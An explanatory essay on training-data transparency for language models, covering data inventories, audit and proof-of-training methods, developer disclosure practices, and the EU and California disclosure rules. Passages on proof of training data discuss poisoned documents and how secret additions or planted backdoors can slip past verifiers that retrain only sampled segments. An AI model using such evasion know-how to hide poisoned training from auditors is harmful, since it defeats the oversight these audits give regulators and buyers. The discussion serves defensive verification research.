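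Even with perfect evidence, the argument has a gap, because models that behave alike can rely on different things. Suppose two models both give the bank's fee as 2.5 percent, but one learned it from the bank's website and the other from a price comparison site. If the developers retrained both without the bank's pages, only the first would lose the answer. If reliance is defined as the result of a change, the two models rely on different inputs, and their lists would show this even though their answers match. The experiments support only the weaker conclusion that a buyer who cares about behavior alone may learn little by comparing two lists.

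### Blended sources

The deepest objection is that, for many answers, there may be nothing for a list to state:

1. To state what an answer relies on is to name the source it came from.
2. Training combines millions of sources in one set of weights, so many answers come from no source in particular.
3. Therefore, for those answers, no list can state what they rely on.

Duplicated pages show the difficulty best. If five websites carry the bank's price list and the model can learn the fee from any one copy, the answer relies on none of the five under the removal test, even though the model would no longer give that answer if all five were removed.

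The image experiment by Kadkhodaie and colleagues suggests that blending is a matter of degree. Generators trained on 100 photographs or fewer produced near copies of individual training pictures, so each output had an obvious source. With 1,000, the output still resembled a particular picture but was distorted in places. With 100,000, it no longer resembled any picture in the training set. Language model outputs probably span a similar range, from a recited famous speech to an ordinary polite sentence.

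Defenders can reject the first premise. An answer may rely on a group of sources together even when it relies on no single member, and researchers can estimate such effects by training models on different subsets of the data. *Small-to-Large Generalization* (2025) explains a method of this kind called datamodels. It approximates the output of a model trained on a subset as

output ≈ b + the sum of the scores s of all examples in the subset

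where b is a constant and the scores are the numbers that best fit the models actually trained. The estimated effect of removing a group is the sum of its members' scores.

A linear formula often works reasonably well, but it can fail, as the five price lists show. Suppose that each subset includes each copy with probability one half, and that the model can state the fee whenever at least one copy is included. If a given copy is included, the model can always state the fee. If that copy is left out, the model can still state it 15 times out of 16, because the subset usually includes at least one of the other four. The best-fitting score for each copy is the difference, 1/16. The five scores add up to 5/16, but the total should be 1, because the model can always state the fee with all five copies and never without them. If the researcher treats the five copies as one input and includes or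 removes them together, the score is 1, which is correct.

An inventory may group the data in the wrong way, since the five copies could belong to five different datasets, each with its own entry. The argument from blending shows that a list arranged by dataset and supplier may have no entry for what an answer relies on, though it doesn't show that reliance is unreal.

### What a list leaves out about people

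Some critics focus more on how people make and use models than on how the models work. In *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide*, Orr (2026) argues that knowing what a dataset includes reveals little about why its makers included it. California and the European Union now require developers to publish summaries of their training data, but Orr doubts that more detailed summaries would produce accountability. An entry such as "web text" doesn't show how a company's crawler finds pages or which ones it collects first. Research on crawlers suggests that these choices can favor older, well-linked, English-language institutional sites. Documentation written afterwards also tends to make an improvised process look orderly and its decisions indisputable. In earlier interviews with dataset creators, Orr (2024) found that datasets reflect their makers' personal judgments and trade-offs.

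The objection is important, but it concerns accountability more than reliance. If two teams collect exactly the same pages for different reasons and train in exactly the same way, they get the same model. Reasons matter because people can dispute them, and because they help a reader guess what is missing. For example, anyone who knew the purpose of the filter for "bad" words could have predicted some of what it would wrongly discard.

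A developer can write reasons down. Gebru and colleagues begin the datasheet with questions about motivation. Kroll (2018) recommended that policy require a record of the assumptions and choices behind a computer system, instead of an explanation for each thing the system does. Orr's worry about tidy retrospective accounts applies to these records too, unless people write them as they work.

Ananny and Crawford made a broader objection in *Seeing without knowing* (2018), before large language models were in common use. They criticized the assumption that people who can see inside a system will understand it and be able to govern it. The gap between seeing and understanding is one of the ten limits of transparency they describe. They cite image-recognition programs that failed on people with dark skin, or mislabeled them offensively. The engineers had full access to the programs and still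 could not say precisely where the fault lay, so a customer with only a published list of parts will not be able to either.

Ananny and Crawford write that access to a system's code may be necessary for holding it accountable, but is not enough. They propose examining a system together with the people and institutions around it. They also argue that people learn about complex systems by interacting with them and watching how they respond, and this part of their argument leads most directly to an alternative to lists.

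### Describing a model by testing it

If the result of training can't be determined from its inputs, the obvious alternative is to describe the result itself. A tester asks the model many questions, records the answers, and publishes what the model can and can't do. The three arguments from training don't affect this method, because a test measures the finished weights whatever the seed and doesn't require deciding which source deserves credit. The bank could ask its assistant several hundred questions about fees, then repeat them with altered figures in the fee schedule to learn how often the assistant follows the document. Mitchell and colleagues' model cards already consist largely of test results.

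However, a test covers only the situations the tester thought of. For *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained 270 small models to judge strings of brackets. Every string in the training data fitted two rules equally well, one based on having equal numbers of opening and closing brackets and the other on whether the brackets nest properly. All 270 models scored at least 99 percent on new strings of the same type. Li and colleagues then tried strings such as ")(", which have equal numbers but do not nest. Some models accepted these strings, others rejected them, and a few judged them by the first bracket alone. The number of layers and a training setting explained most of the variation, and the seed explained some of the rest.

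A customer who had run only the ordinary test would have thought all 270 models equally good. Reading the list of training data could have shown the customer that the data contained no string on which the rules disagreed, and so where a further test was needed, but it would not have shown which rule a given model had learned. Li and colleagues found that patterns in how a model internally processed familiar strings often predicted what it would do with unfamiliar ones.

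Test results also mislead if the model learned the answers during training, because it may then score well without being able to handle similar questions. Kandpal and colleagues avoided this mistake because they had a record of their training data. When they compared their dataset with others, they left out a common test called WinoGrande because it was among the material they had collected for training. *Zuse* (2026), which presents a model for European languages, does not disclose the training data and acknowledges that readers have to trust its statement that the sources of its main test suite were excluded. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026), who writes about AI risk, raises the related concern that when companies report results on tests of whether a model behaves as intended, it is hard to tell whether training simply taught the model to do well on those tests.

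The bank should write new test questions after the model's training has ended, because the model can't have been trained on them. New questions don't help a buyer interpret the published scores, which are usually the only results available before the purchase. Outsiders also can't easily find the overlap by questioning the model. Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* that different sources often contain the same material, which makes it hard to tell from a model's behavior which ones the developer used.

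Some facts about a model's history leave no trace in its behavior. Shen and colleagues observe that questioning a model cannot reveal whether people consented to the use of their data. For personal information, they call disclosure a necessary first step that does not protect anybody by itself. *Policy Questions Blog 1*, a policy statement from the AI company Hugging Face, takes the same position on data sources more generally. It says that minimal information about them is not enough for full accountability but is needed for other forms of regulation.

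This is the best general reply to the critics, who mostly show that a list is insufficient, but it does not show that a list is necessary for every purpose. The bank can find out whether its assistant follows the fee schedule without a list, but it needs one, or the developer's word, to know whether a model that scored high on a published banking test was trained on the answers.

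## The view that a list is worth what can be checked

A developer's claim that a model never saw the answers to a published test is worth little if nobody else can check it. People who hold the third view apply this standard to every line of an inventory. Shen and colleagues, who make the fullest case for this view, write that transparency is "only useful insofar as it can be effectively audited and enforced".

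People who hold this view cite food labels as a warning, though supporters of AI inventories usually cite them as a success. In 1994 the US Food and Drug Administration tested random samples of food products and found that 48 percent misstated their vitamin A and C content, yet the agency stopped using random sampling to check labels. A laboratory can measure the vitamins in food, but nobody can extract a list of training data from a model's weights, so a false entry in an AI inventory is harder to expose than a false food label.

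### Levels of disclosure

Shen and colleagues sort disclosures by what an outsider receives. Levels 1a and 1b consist of statements about the data, and levels 2a to 2c give some form of access to it.

| Level | What the developer provides | Example for the bank's base model |
|---|---|---|
| 1a. Dataset information | A description of the contents and processing | "Filtered web text, which may include personal information" |
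| 1b. Supply chain information | A description of how the developer obtained the data | Vendors, licenses, consent, pay of the people who labeled it |
| 2a. Membership access | A yes or no for any document an outsider submits | Whether the data includes the bank's old price list |
| 2b. Subset access | Part of the data, or the prompts that generated it | A random sample of 10,000 pages |
| 2c. Full access | All the data from one or more stages | Every page used in pretraining |

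They then match 14 public aims to the least disclosure that would serve each one. Descriptions are enough for ten of them, such as choosing a product that doesn't use personal data or learning how a company paid its data workers. Three need membership access, and the last, judging whether the data represents a population, needs a sample or the whole collection.

Their table also shows what is needed to verify each disclosure, which can be much more than the disclosure itself provides. A description may be enough to tell citizens that a dataset contains personal information, but a regulator may need the dataset itself to confirm the description. The laws in California and the European Union mostly require descriptions, and Shen and colleagues found no policy that requires membership access.

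### A customer's question and a regulator's question

Suppose a customer once complained about the bank on a public forum, under her own name, and wants to know whether the base model's training data includes her post. A statement that the data "may include personal information" doesn't answer her question. The least the developer could disclose to answer it is a yes or no to a membership query, in which she submits the text of her post.

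She can check a "no" only in a limited way, by asking the model about herself. If it recites her post, the developer's answer looks false, but this isn't conclusive, because Shen and colleagues cite research in which language models completed, word for word, passages that were not in their training data. If the model doesn't recite the post, she learns almost nothing, since a model can be trained on a text without being able to reproduce it. She therefore can't confirm a true "no" without help from someone who has the data.

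A regulator might ask whether a model trained on the questions in a published banking test. Shen and colleagues distinguish two aims this question could serve. If the regulator wants general assurance that the developer kept test questions out, they ask only for a description of how the developer processed the data. If it wants to check particular questions, it needs membership access, which would let it submit all 500 questions and count the matches. The description is weak by their own standard, because they concede that nobody can verify a whole processing pipeline and that a model's behavior may at best reveal significant omissions.

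Even with full access, a regulator must decide what counts as a match. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) looked for documents absent from the training data of OLMo 2, an open model. It searched 8.3 tebibytes of released data for word-for-word overlaps of at least 40 words and removed 156 candidate documents, but shorter or heavily reworded overlaps may remain. Many multiple-choice questions have fewer than 40 words, so the same search could miss them. A regulator could search for shorter strings, but would then get more false alarms from phrases that are common on the web.

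### Precision and recall

A declaration can be wrong by listing inputs the developer did not use or by omitting inputs it did use. Shen and colleagues measure the first error by precision (the share of declared inputs that the developer used) and the second by recall (the share of used inputs that the developer declared).

Suppose a developer declares ten datasets but used only eight of them, along with eight others it did not declare. The list's precision is 8/10, or 80 percent, and its recall is 8/16, or 50 percent.

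An outsider can test precision one entry at a time. For each declared dataset, a statistical test can compare how well the model predicts text from that dataset with how well it predicts similar text that it can't have seen. These tests sometimes give wrong results, but the outsider at least knows which ten to run.

Recall is different. Once the outsider has confirmed eight entries, recall is

8 / (8 + u)

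where u is the number of datasets that the developer used without declaring them. The ten tests don't depend on u. They would give the same results if u were 0, for a recall of 100 percent, or 800, for a recall of 1 percent. An outsider who suspects a particular undeclared dataset can test for it, and finding two would show that recall is at most 8/10. Each discovery lowers the maximum, but an unsuccessful search doesn't raise the minimum, because the developer may have used something that nobody thought to look for.

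Developers can exploit this by declaring only a few well-known datasets, which will pass every test of precision, or by listing everything they might conceivably have used, which gets high recall but tells readers very little. Shen and colleagues give a precedent from food labels. After US rules required labels to declare sesame, more products listed it, because producers were unlikely to face a penalty for over-reporting. An entry such as "publicly available web pages" is a similar form of over-reporting.

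To establish recall, someone would have to account for the whole training run. A record that matches every change in the weights to declared data would rule out undeclared data.

### Answers from the developer and from an auditor

Membership queries are the easiest way to let people ask about a private dataset. The developer builds a search index and uses it to answer questions, but the answers come without proof, so the customer has to trust the developer completely.

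A developer can make its answers more credible by committing to the data before training. It computes a hash of every document, hashes the results in pairs, repeats this until one hash remains, and publishes that hash. Nobody can feasibly change a document afterwards without changing the published hash. To prove that the collection contains the customer's post, the developer reveals only the hashes needed to compute the published hash from the post's own hash. For 6 billion documents that takes 33 hashes, and the other documents stay secret.

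This makes a "yes" easy to check, but a "no" is less useful, because a copy of the customer's post with one comma missing would have a different hash. Shen and colleagues consider this need for an exact match a key drawback of cryptographic methods.

The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes a more flexible design called ZkAudit. The developer commits to the dataset and the weights, and proves that training on that dataset produced those weights. Auditors can later request any calculation on the hidden data, and the developer returns the result with a proof that it is correct. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) proposes answering audit requests in the same way. The calculation could in principle be a search that matches text despite missing commas, but the design depends on a proof of training, which takes far more computation than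 a search.

The alternative is to let an auditor see the data under a duty of confidentiality. A US district court has already allowed copyright owners to inspect OpenAI's training data. Shen and colleagues worry that a non-technical inspector would search for exact strings and miss paraphrases and translations. This problem has more to do with skill and time than with access, but government agencies have few AI experts.

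The developer also has to trust the inspector. An article in Lawfare, a US publication on law and security, argues that software can make a better inspector than a person because people remember what they see. Both sides can read the program beforehand and confirm that it transmits only the agreed answer. The nonprofit OpenMined, the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic have demonstrated such an arrangement. However, neither a person nor a program can tell from a collection of documents alone whether the developer trained on that collection and nothing else.

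### Replaying parts of the training

The simplest way to link data to a model is a signature. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (2026) describes a scheme in which a developer signs a statement of the data, code and settings and attaches it to the hash of a specific model file. This takes very little effort and stops anyone from passing off one model's statement as another's. The signature doesn't show that the statement is true, so the buyer still has to trust the signer.

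Repeating the whole training run would be a much stronger check. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) called this unworkable, partly because developers would probably refuse to hand over their data and weights. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) write in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* that a government that regularly repeated training runs would need as much computing power for audits as all AI developers combined.

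Choi and colleagues introduced the term "proof of training data" for any procedure by which a developer can convince a verifier of what data produced a set of weights. In their version, the developer gives the verifier the data, the code and a series of checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training. The verifier then relies on three checks:

- A model predicts a text unusually well just after training on it, and this advantage then fades. Each checkpoint should show the advantage for the data that the developer claims to have used just before it.
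- A hash of the whole dataset determines the order of the data. Changing a single character would change the entire order, which makes it hard to invent a false dataset that fits the checkpoints.
- The verifier can retrain suspicious segments and compare the resulting weights with the developer's.

Choi and colleagues tried this on a 124-million-parameter model with 18 segments of training. The new tests used 1.3 percent as much computation as the training. They could distinguish honestly reported segments from ones where the developer had skipped as little as 5 percent of the declared data.

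Secret additions were harder to find. The memorization check missed them because the verifier did not know which undeclared texts to try. Retraining an affected segment did reveal them, but if only one of the 18 segments is altered, a verifier with enough compute to retrain just two, chosen at random, has a one-in-nine chance of picking it. Large additions leave an unusual jump in the weights that shows where to look, but modest ones may not. Choi and colleagues therefore say that their method can't yet detect copyright violations or planted backdoors. It also doesn't cover reinforcement learning, which developers now use in post-training, and it requires the developer to trust the verifier with its data and weights.

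In *Training Witnesses*, Liu and Sharma (2026) narrow this gap by recording every step of training. At each step, their software extends a signed chain with a hash of the data and fingerprints of the weights before and after the update. Each step has to start from the weights the previous step produced, so the developer can't add unrecorded training between steps. The software also replays about 1 percent of the steps, chosen at random, to check that the recorded data produces the recorded change.

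If each step has a 1 percent chance of replay, the chance that replay catches at least one of k falsified steps is

1 − 0.99^k

The chance of detection is 1 percent for a single step, 63 percent for 100 steps and more than 99 percent for 500. The method would almost certainly expose a developer that hid poisoned documents in 500 separate steps, but it would usually miss one undeclared web page.

Liu and Sharma tested models of up to 2 billion parameters. For the largest, the record-keeping increased training time by at most 19 percent and memory use by at most 11 percent. The record can also show a buyer that the list omits data that went into the model, without revealing what that data was. The fast version relies on a disguised program that runs on the developer's machines, and the buyer must trust that the developer can't forge or alter its output.

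### Protected hardware and mathematical proofs

Some processors have a protected area that the machine's owner can't read or alter, and that can sign reports on what it has run. Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues (2026), in *PAL\*M*, trained models on such hardware from Intel and NVIDIA, and hashed each record as the model used it. The resulting report identifies the training data without revealing it. Hashing added at most 5.61 percent to the time needed to train a 124-million-parameter model on the same hardware, and at most 2.27 percent to the time needed to fine-tune three models with about 4 to 8 billion parameters.

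With this method, the buyer trusts Intel and NVIDIA instead of the developer. Chantasantitam and colleagues leave out physical attacks on the hardware, which is a serious omission if the machines are in the developer's own building. They also leave training across many machines to future work. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) considers it impractical to train a large model inside protected hardware, so it fine-tunes on ordinary machines and recomputes samples inside the protected hardware afterwards.

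A zero-knowledge proof is a cryptographic way to show that a computation was correct without revealing the private data involved or having to trust a chip maker. Tan, Gascón and colleagues (2025) explain in *Founding Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training on Optimum Vicinity* that such a proof can show that a developer correctly trained a model on a committed dataset, while revealing nothing else about the model or the dataset. Anyone can check the proof, and its guarantee rests on cryptographic assumptions.

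The obstacle is the cost of producing a proof. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) reports that proving a single fine-tuning step takes two to four minutes for models of 3 to 13 billion parameters, about a thousand times as long as the step. At that ratio, proving the largest Olmo 3 model's $2.75 million training run would cost about $2.75 billion.

Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang (2026) argue in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* that a different design could be far cheaper. The developer would commit to its data, starting weights and model structure in advance, devices on the network would record traffic between machines, and the developer would prove only randomly chosen parts of the run. They estimate that this would add 2 to 10 percent to the training cost of a 405-billion-parameter model, not counting the cost of the proofs. These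 figures are partly projections, and they expect a deployable proof of concept to take about three years. The design does not yet cover reinforcement learning.

*zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to prove a model's test result instead of its training history. The developer commits to the finished weights, the auditor then chooses the test material, and the developer proves the model's score on it without revealing the weights. For a 13-billion-parameter model, the main operations took 131 seconds to prove. This would suit the regulator with the banking test, who could choose new questions once the weights are fixed. It would not help the customer who asked about her forum post, because a score doesn't establish what was in the training data.

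Even a perfect proof of training data would identify texts by their content, not their origin. It would not, for example, reveal Llama's part in selecting SmolLM3's mathematics data. If a developer starts from another company's weights, the proof covers only the developer's own training. A declaration could therefore list every training text and still omit the models that wrote or selected them.

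### Where the three views part

Supporters of complete lists, their critics, and those who count only what someone can check expect different answers to six questions:

- Do developers disclose enough in practice for their lists to be useful?
- When a system receives documents, do its answers come from those documents or from the model's weights?
- How much of a system's behavior do its published prompts and tool lists explain?
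- Can researchers trace what a model does to particular training data?
- Can outsiders detect training data that a developer did not declare?
- Can outsiders detect an undeclared base model, or a teacher whose outputs a developer used for training?

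## What developers disclose in practice

The companies behind the best-known commercial models publish too little about their training data to support the lookups that make an inventory useful. If the bank wanted to know whether its base model had learned from a particular poisoned dataset, it would usually find a phrase such as "publicly available data" instead of dataset names and versions. Much smaller developers publish complete lists of their datasets, so thin disclosure must be partly a choice. Laws in the European Union and California now require some disclosure, and comparing what companies published before and after shows how much effect the laws had.

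### Thirteen companies on a 100-point index

The broadest comparison of developers is *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), the third edition of an annual scorecard. It scores 13 companies on 100 indicators, each a specific kind of information a company could publish. Of these, 34 concern what goes into a model, and the rest concern the model itself and its use after release. The researchers asked companies to submit their own reports, but compiled the information themselves for six: Alibaba, Anthropic, DeepSeek, Midjourney, Mistral and xAI.

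The mean score in the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index was 40.69 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024 and close to the 37 in the first edition in 2023. xAI and Midjourney scored lowest, with 14 points each. IBM scored 95, the highest score in the index's history, and disclosed six items that no other company did.

Part of the fall comes from changes to the index. Wan and colleagues rewrote many indicators for 2025 and added companies, including xAI and DeepSeek, that earlier editions had left out. But most of the companies they had scored the year before also lost points: Mistral lost 37, Meta 29 and OpenAI 14. A few had stopped publishing information they used to disclose, which a change of indicators can't explain. In 2024 AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, gave figures for the computation, energy and carbon emissions of its training, but in 2025 it gave none of them.

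Twenty indicators concern training data. Twelve cover how the company acquired it, three cover how the company processed it, and five cover properties such as its size and languages. The standard is fairly lenient. For each way of acquiring data, such as licensing it or paying people to write it, one indicator requires companies to disclose only their top five sources. Even so, Wan and colleagues found that training data was among the topics companies disclosed least about.

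No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests it reported results on. The bank would need this figure to interpret a published score on a banking test.

Developers that release their weights scored higher on average, but they fall into two groups. IBM and AI21 Labs averaged 81, while DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba averaged 30. Anyone can download and run a model from the second group and still learn little about what went into it.

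### Bills of materials with blank fields

The index doesn't cover individuals and small teams, who publish most models. Many of them upload their work to Hugging Face, which hosts millions of models. Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026), in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, measured what a bill of materials for these models would contain. They collected records of 2.9 million models and kept the 97,940 with more than 100 downloads. An open-source tool put the information from each model's page into a standard machine-readable file and scored the file out of 100 based on the fields it had filled.

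Every file had all the fields the format requires, but those fields hold only the minimum needed to identify the model. The fields specific to AI, such as limitations, safety risks and environmental impact, were often empty, and many files lacked even a meaningful description of the model.

The score counts the fields a publisher has filled in, whether or not the entries are true, so it measures neither the precision nor the recall of what the publisher declares. A blank field is also ambiguous, because the publisher may have put the information in a linked paper that the tool did not search.

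### The European form and the Californian list

The EU's AI Act requires anyone who offers a general-purpose AI model in the EU to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of its training content. General-purpose AI model is the Act's term for roughly what this field calls a foundation model. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, published a six-page form for the purpose in July 2025. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, describe its three sections:

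- General information: the developer, the model, any earlier model it modifies, and the type and amount of training data
- Data sources: public datasets, private datasets, crawled web pages, user data, synthetic data, and anything else
- Data processing: how the developer respected objections from copyright holders and removed illegal content

The developer gives the amount of data by ticking a range. For text, the middle range runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens, so Olmo 3's pretraining mix of about 6 trillion tokens would fall in the same range as a collection a thousandth of its size. Open Future, a European think tank that had drafted a blueprint for the form, complains in *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough* that it had proposed precise figures but the AI Office settled for broad ranges.

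The European form is better than the G7 agencies' list in two respects. It has fields for the latest date on which the developer collected data and for the models that generated synthetic data. The bank could use the date to work out how recent a fee the weights could contain. The form has no field for models that graded or filtered the data, so a developer could complete it correctly without mentioning that Llama helped select SmolLM3's mathematics pages.

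California's law, AB 2013, took effect on January 1, 2026, and covers generative AI systems released since 2022, including free ones. Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, goes through its 12 topics. A developer must publish, in summary form:

1. The sources or owners of the datasets
2. How the data serves the purpose of the system
3. The number of data points, as a range or estimate if necessary
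4. The types of data points
5. Whether copyright, trademarks or patents protect any of the data, or all of it is in the public domain
6. Whether the developer bought or licensed the data
7. Whether it includes personal information
8. Whether it includes aggregate consumer information
9. Whether and why the developer cleaned or processed it
10. When the developer collected it, and whether collection continues
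11. When the developer first used it
12. Whether the system used synthetic data

The law has no exemption for small companies. Sharron, Agarwal and Fattal (2026) point out in *Exploring California's Generative AI Training Data Transparency Act* that it also applies to companies that fine-tune a model or otherwise modify it substantially. If the bank fine-tuned its base model and offered the assistant to Californians, it would probably have to publish its own summary.

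Both laws cover only training data, so disclosure of system prompts, document stores and search tools, three of the four lines in the bank's inventory, would remain voluntary. Neither law gives people a way to ask about a single work. An illustrator who wonders whether a model was trained on one of her drawings may, according to Popular AI, learn the name of a dataset and when the developer collected it. She would then have to search for the drawing herself.

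### Before enforcement

The European duty applied from August 2, 2025, but the AI Office could not enforce it until a year later. Meanwhile, the largest developers mostly continued as before. Open Future notes in *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* that OpenAI released GPT-5 days after the rules took effect and Google released Gemini 3 that November, each with only a very brief description of the training data in the model card. Mistral included a section on training data in its technical documentation, but Open Future says it also fell far short of the form.

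Anthropic's documents from the period follow the same pattern. Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report*, part of the evidence for the index, quotes the company as saying that its web crawler obeys site owners' instructions and does not enter password-protected pages. The Stanford team found no specific sources disclosed for Claude 4. Anthropic's privacy policy, in a copy kept by the website ConductAtlas, lists kinds of sources, including public internet pages, datasets from commercial partners, material from users and crowd workers, and data the company generates itself. These statements describe how Anthropic collects data, which matters to site owners, but the bank could not use them to look anything up.

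In January 2026 Blankvoort and colleagues searched for summaries that followed the EU form and found four, none of them from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral or xAI. They also found a similar document for Microsoft's Phi-4 that did not mention the AI Act. They turned the form into 242 checks, such as whether a contact address was present or a description was clear, and gave the important ones more weight. Their transparency score measures how clear, complete, consistent and correct the information is, and their usefulness score measures whether people can find and understand the document well enough to act on it.

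| Model | Developer | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus | Swiss AI Initiative | 92.9% | 97.1% |
| Bielik v3 | SpeakLeash | 88.0% | 71.1% |
| Bria 3.2 | Bria AI | 87.0% | 94.7% |
| SmolLM3 | Hugging Face | 82.5% | 86.0% |
| Phi-4 | Microsoft | 33.3% | 24.5% |

The Phi-4 document does not answer a question about whether Microsoft trained the model on public data. The response given is "Microsoft follows all relevant laws and regulations pertaining to personal information", which addresses legal compliance instead.

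The scores depend on more than how much each developer disclosed. SmolLM3 lost points because readers could not easily save its web page as a file. Bria reported that it trained only on licensed data, for which the form requires little detail, so it earned a high score with fewer facts than Apertus had to provide. The reviewers also judged the documents rather than the datasets behind them, so a clear and complete summary could get an excellent score even if it was false.

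### After August 2, 2026

One of the missing summaries, OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.5* (2026), is dated July 29, four days before the AI Office gained the power to impose fines. By early December, AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency*, a running scorecard that uses the same method as the January review, listed 80 summaries and had graded 64 of them. Each of the six companies that had published nothing in January had by then published at least one.

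The grades run from A+ to F, and those of the largest companies cluster in the lower half:

| Developer | Summaries graded | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swiss AI Initiative (Apertus) | 2 | A, B+ | A+ |
| Google | 2 | C+ | C |
| xAI | 2 | C+, C | C |
| OpenAI | 6 | C+ | D+ |
| Anthropic | 8 | C+ once, otherwise C | D+ |
| Meta | 3 | C | D+ |
| DeepSeek | 1 | D+ | D+ |

The lab also named 46 models that it believed needed a summary but for which it could find none. It calls this analysis preliminary, and it may have missed some summaries because developers don't have to publish them in a fixed place. Fourteen of the 46 models are Google's. Four are from IBM, which came first in Wan and colleagues' index by a wide margin, so a company can evidently do very well on one measure of openness and poorly on another.

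The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, told the news site Euractiv that the Commission had contacted developers who had not published the training data form or had ignored informal questions about copyright. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* adds that officials asked more than 30 companies how they comply with copyright rules. A company can be fined just for ignoring a formal request, and can be fined up to 3 percent of its annual turnover for breaking the Act's rules for these models.

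The AI Office also opened a channel for whistleblowers, which may prove more useful than the form. An employee who worked on the training data may know exactly what a list omits, whereas an outsider can't confirm that the list is complete.

### What OpenAI wrote for GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) is a completed form that shows what grades of C+ and D+ look like. It is seven pages long, and OpenAI answers nearly every question.

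| Field | OpenAI's answer |
|---|---|
| Earlier model that this one modifies | None |
| Amount of text | More than 10 trillion tokens |
| Latest data collection | August 6, 2026, for some of the data |
| Large public datasets | Common Crawl, with a general description of the others |
| Commercially licensed data | Neither yes nor no; "broad partnerships" that may include access to archives |
| Other private datasets | Data from "a diverse set of domains and contexts" |
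| Most relevant websites crawled | Categories, such as patent repositories and government resources |
| User data | Interactions with products such as ChatGPT, subject to users' settings |
| Models that wrote synthetic data | GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6, among others, and unnamed specialized models, some from other companies |

Some of this is useful to the bank, which learns that the weights could contain information about a fee it introduced in the spring of 2026 and that at least three earlier models generated some of the training text. Anthropic's one sentence on Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 mentioned other models without naming them.

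The summary is too general for most lookups, though. Common Crawl is the only named dataset, and OpenAI does not say which Common Crawl releases it used or what remained after filtering. If the poisoned documents came from any other collection, a search of the summary would find nothing, whether or not the model had learned from them. A search for the bank's own website would also find nothing, since the summary lists only broad categories such as "general-interest sites", which may or may not include it.

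The field for crawled websites is probably the most contested. According to MLex's *EU's core data-disclosure requirement for AI models sparks confusion*, developers are supposed to list the top 10 percent, but the scope of that requirement is unclear. OpenAI did not name any websites.

The dates in these disclosures are also unclear. In the European form, OpenAI gives the crawling period as approximately March 2013 to May 2026. In its Californian disclosure, Popular AI reports, the company says it began collecting data around 2018. OpenAI did not exist until 2015, so the 2013 date may refer to when other people first published or archived the pages. Both statements could be true, but readers cannot tell how OpenAI meant them.

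OpenAI also writes that the disclosures apply to "all subsequent releases in the model lifecycle". A summary could therefore cover a later version that had additional training on data OpenAI collected after writing the summary.

The Californian documents are even vaguer. OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* covers all the company's systems together and gives the size of their datasets as "trillions of tokens". PYMNTS's *AI Developers Avoid Details in Initial Training Data Disclosures Under California Statute* (2026) describes OpenAI's and Anthropic's first filings as broad and well short of detailing particular datasets. The law firm Goodwin (2026) expects other developers to model their filings on these two. If they do, the earliest and most cautious answers may become the norm.

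Johnston, who writes about AI companies, argues in *Why is Anthropic's training data disclosure AI-generated?* that Claude wrote Anthropic's filing, citing its headings and bullet points. Formatting is weak evidence of authorship and no evidence of accuracy, which depends on whether someone at the company checked the text.

### xAI's case against California

xAI, the maker of the Grok models, sued California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, in late December 2025 to have the state's training data law, AB 2013, struck down. In its complaint, quoted in Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025), xAI calls the law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime" and says that training datasets are "valuable precisely because they are not public". In January 2026 it asked the court to suspend the law while the case continued.

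xAI makes three main arguments. First, it says the law takes its property without compensation, because a trade secret loses its value once published. It told the appeals court that even a partial account of its sources could show rivals what to collect. Second, it says the law forces it to make public statements about Grok's development, which it considers a breach of the free speech guarantee in the First Amendment to the US Constitution. It argues for strict scrutiny, a test the law would pass only if California proved that it serves a compelling interest and is closely fitted to that interest. Third, it says the law is vague because it doesn't make clear how much detail is enough.

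California replies that the summaries are factual statements about a product, so a less demanding legal test applies. It says they help people compare systems and see where a system's biases might come from. On trade secrets, the state says that the law requires only high-level descriptions and that xAI has not identified any specific secret it would have to publish.

Outside groups have backed the state. The Knight Institute, a free speech organization at Columbia University, argues in *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) that large technology companies control what the public can know about their systems and that disclosure laws weaken this control. *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026), from the AI policy group CAIDP, objects that xAI is claiming other people's personal data and copyrighted work as its own secret. This is a good argument against keeping secret whose data xAI took, but a weaker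 one against keeping secret which sources it selected, because a selection can be valuable even when each source belongs to someone else.

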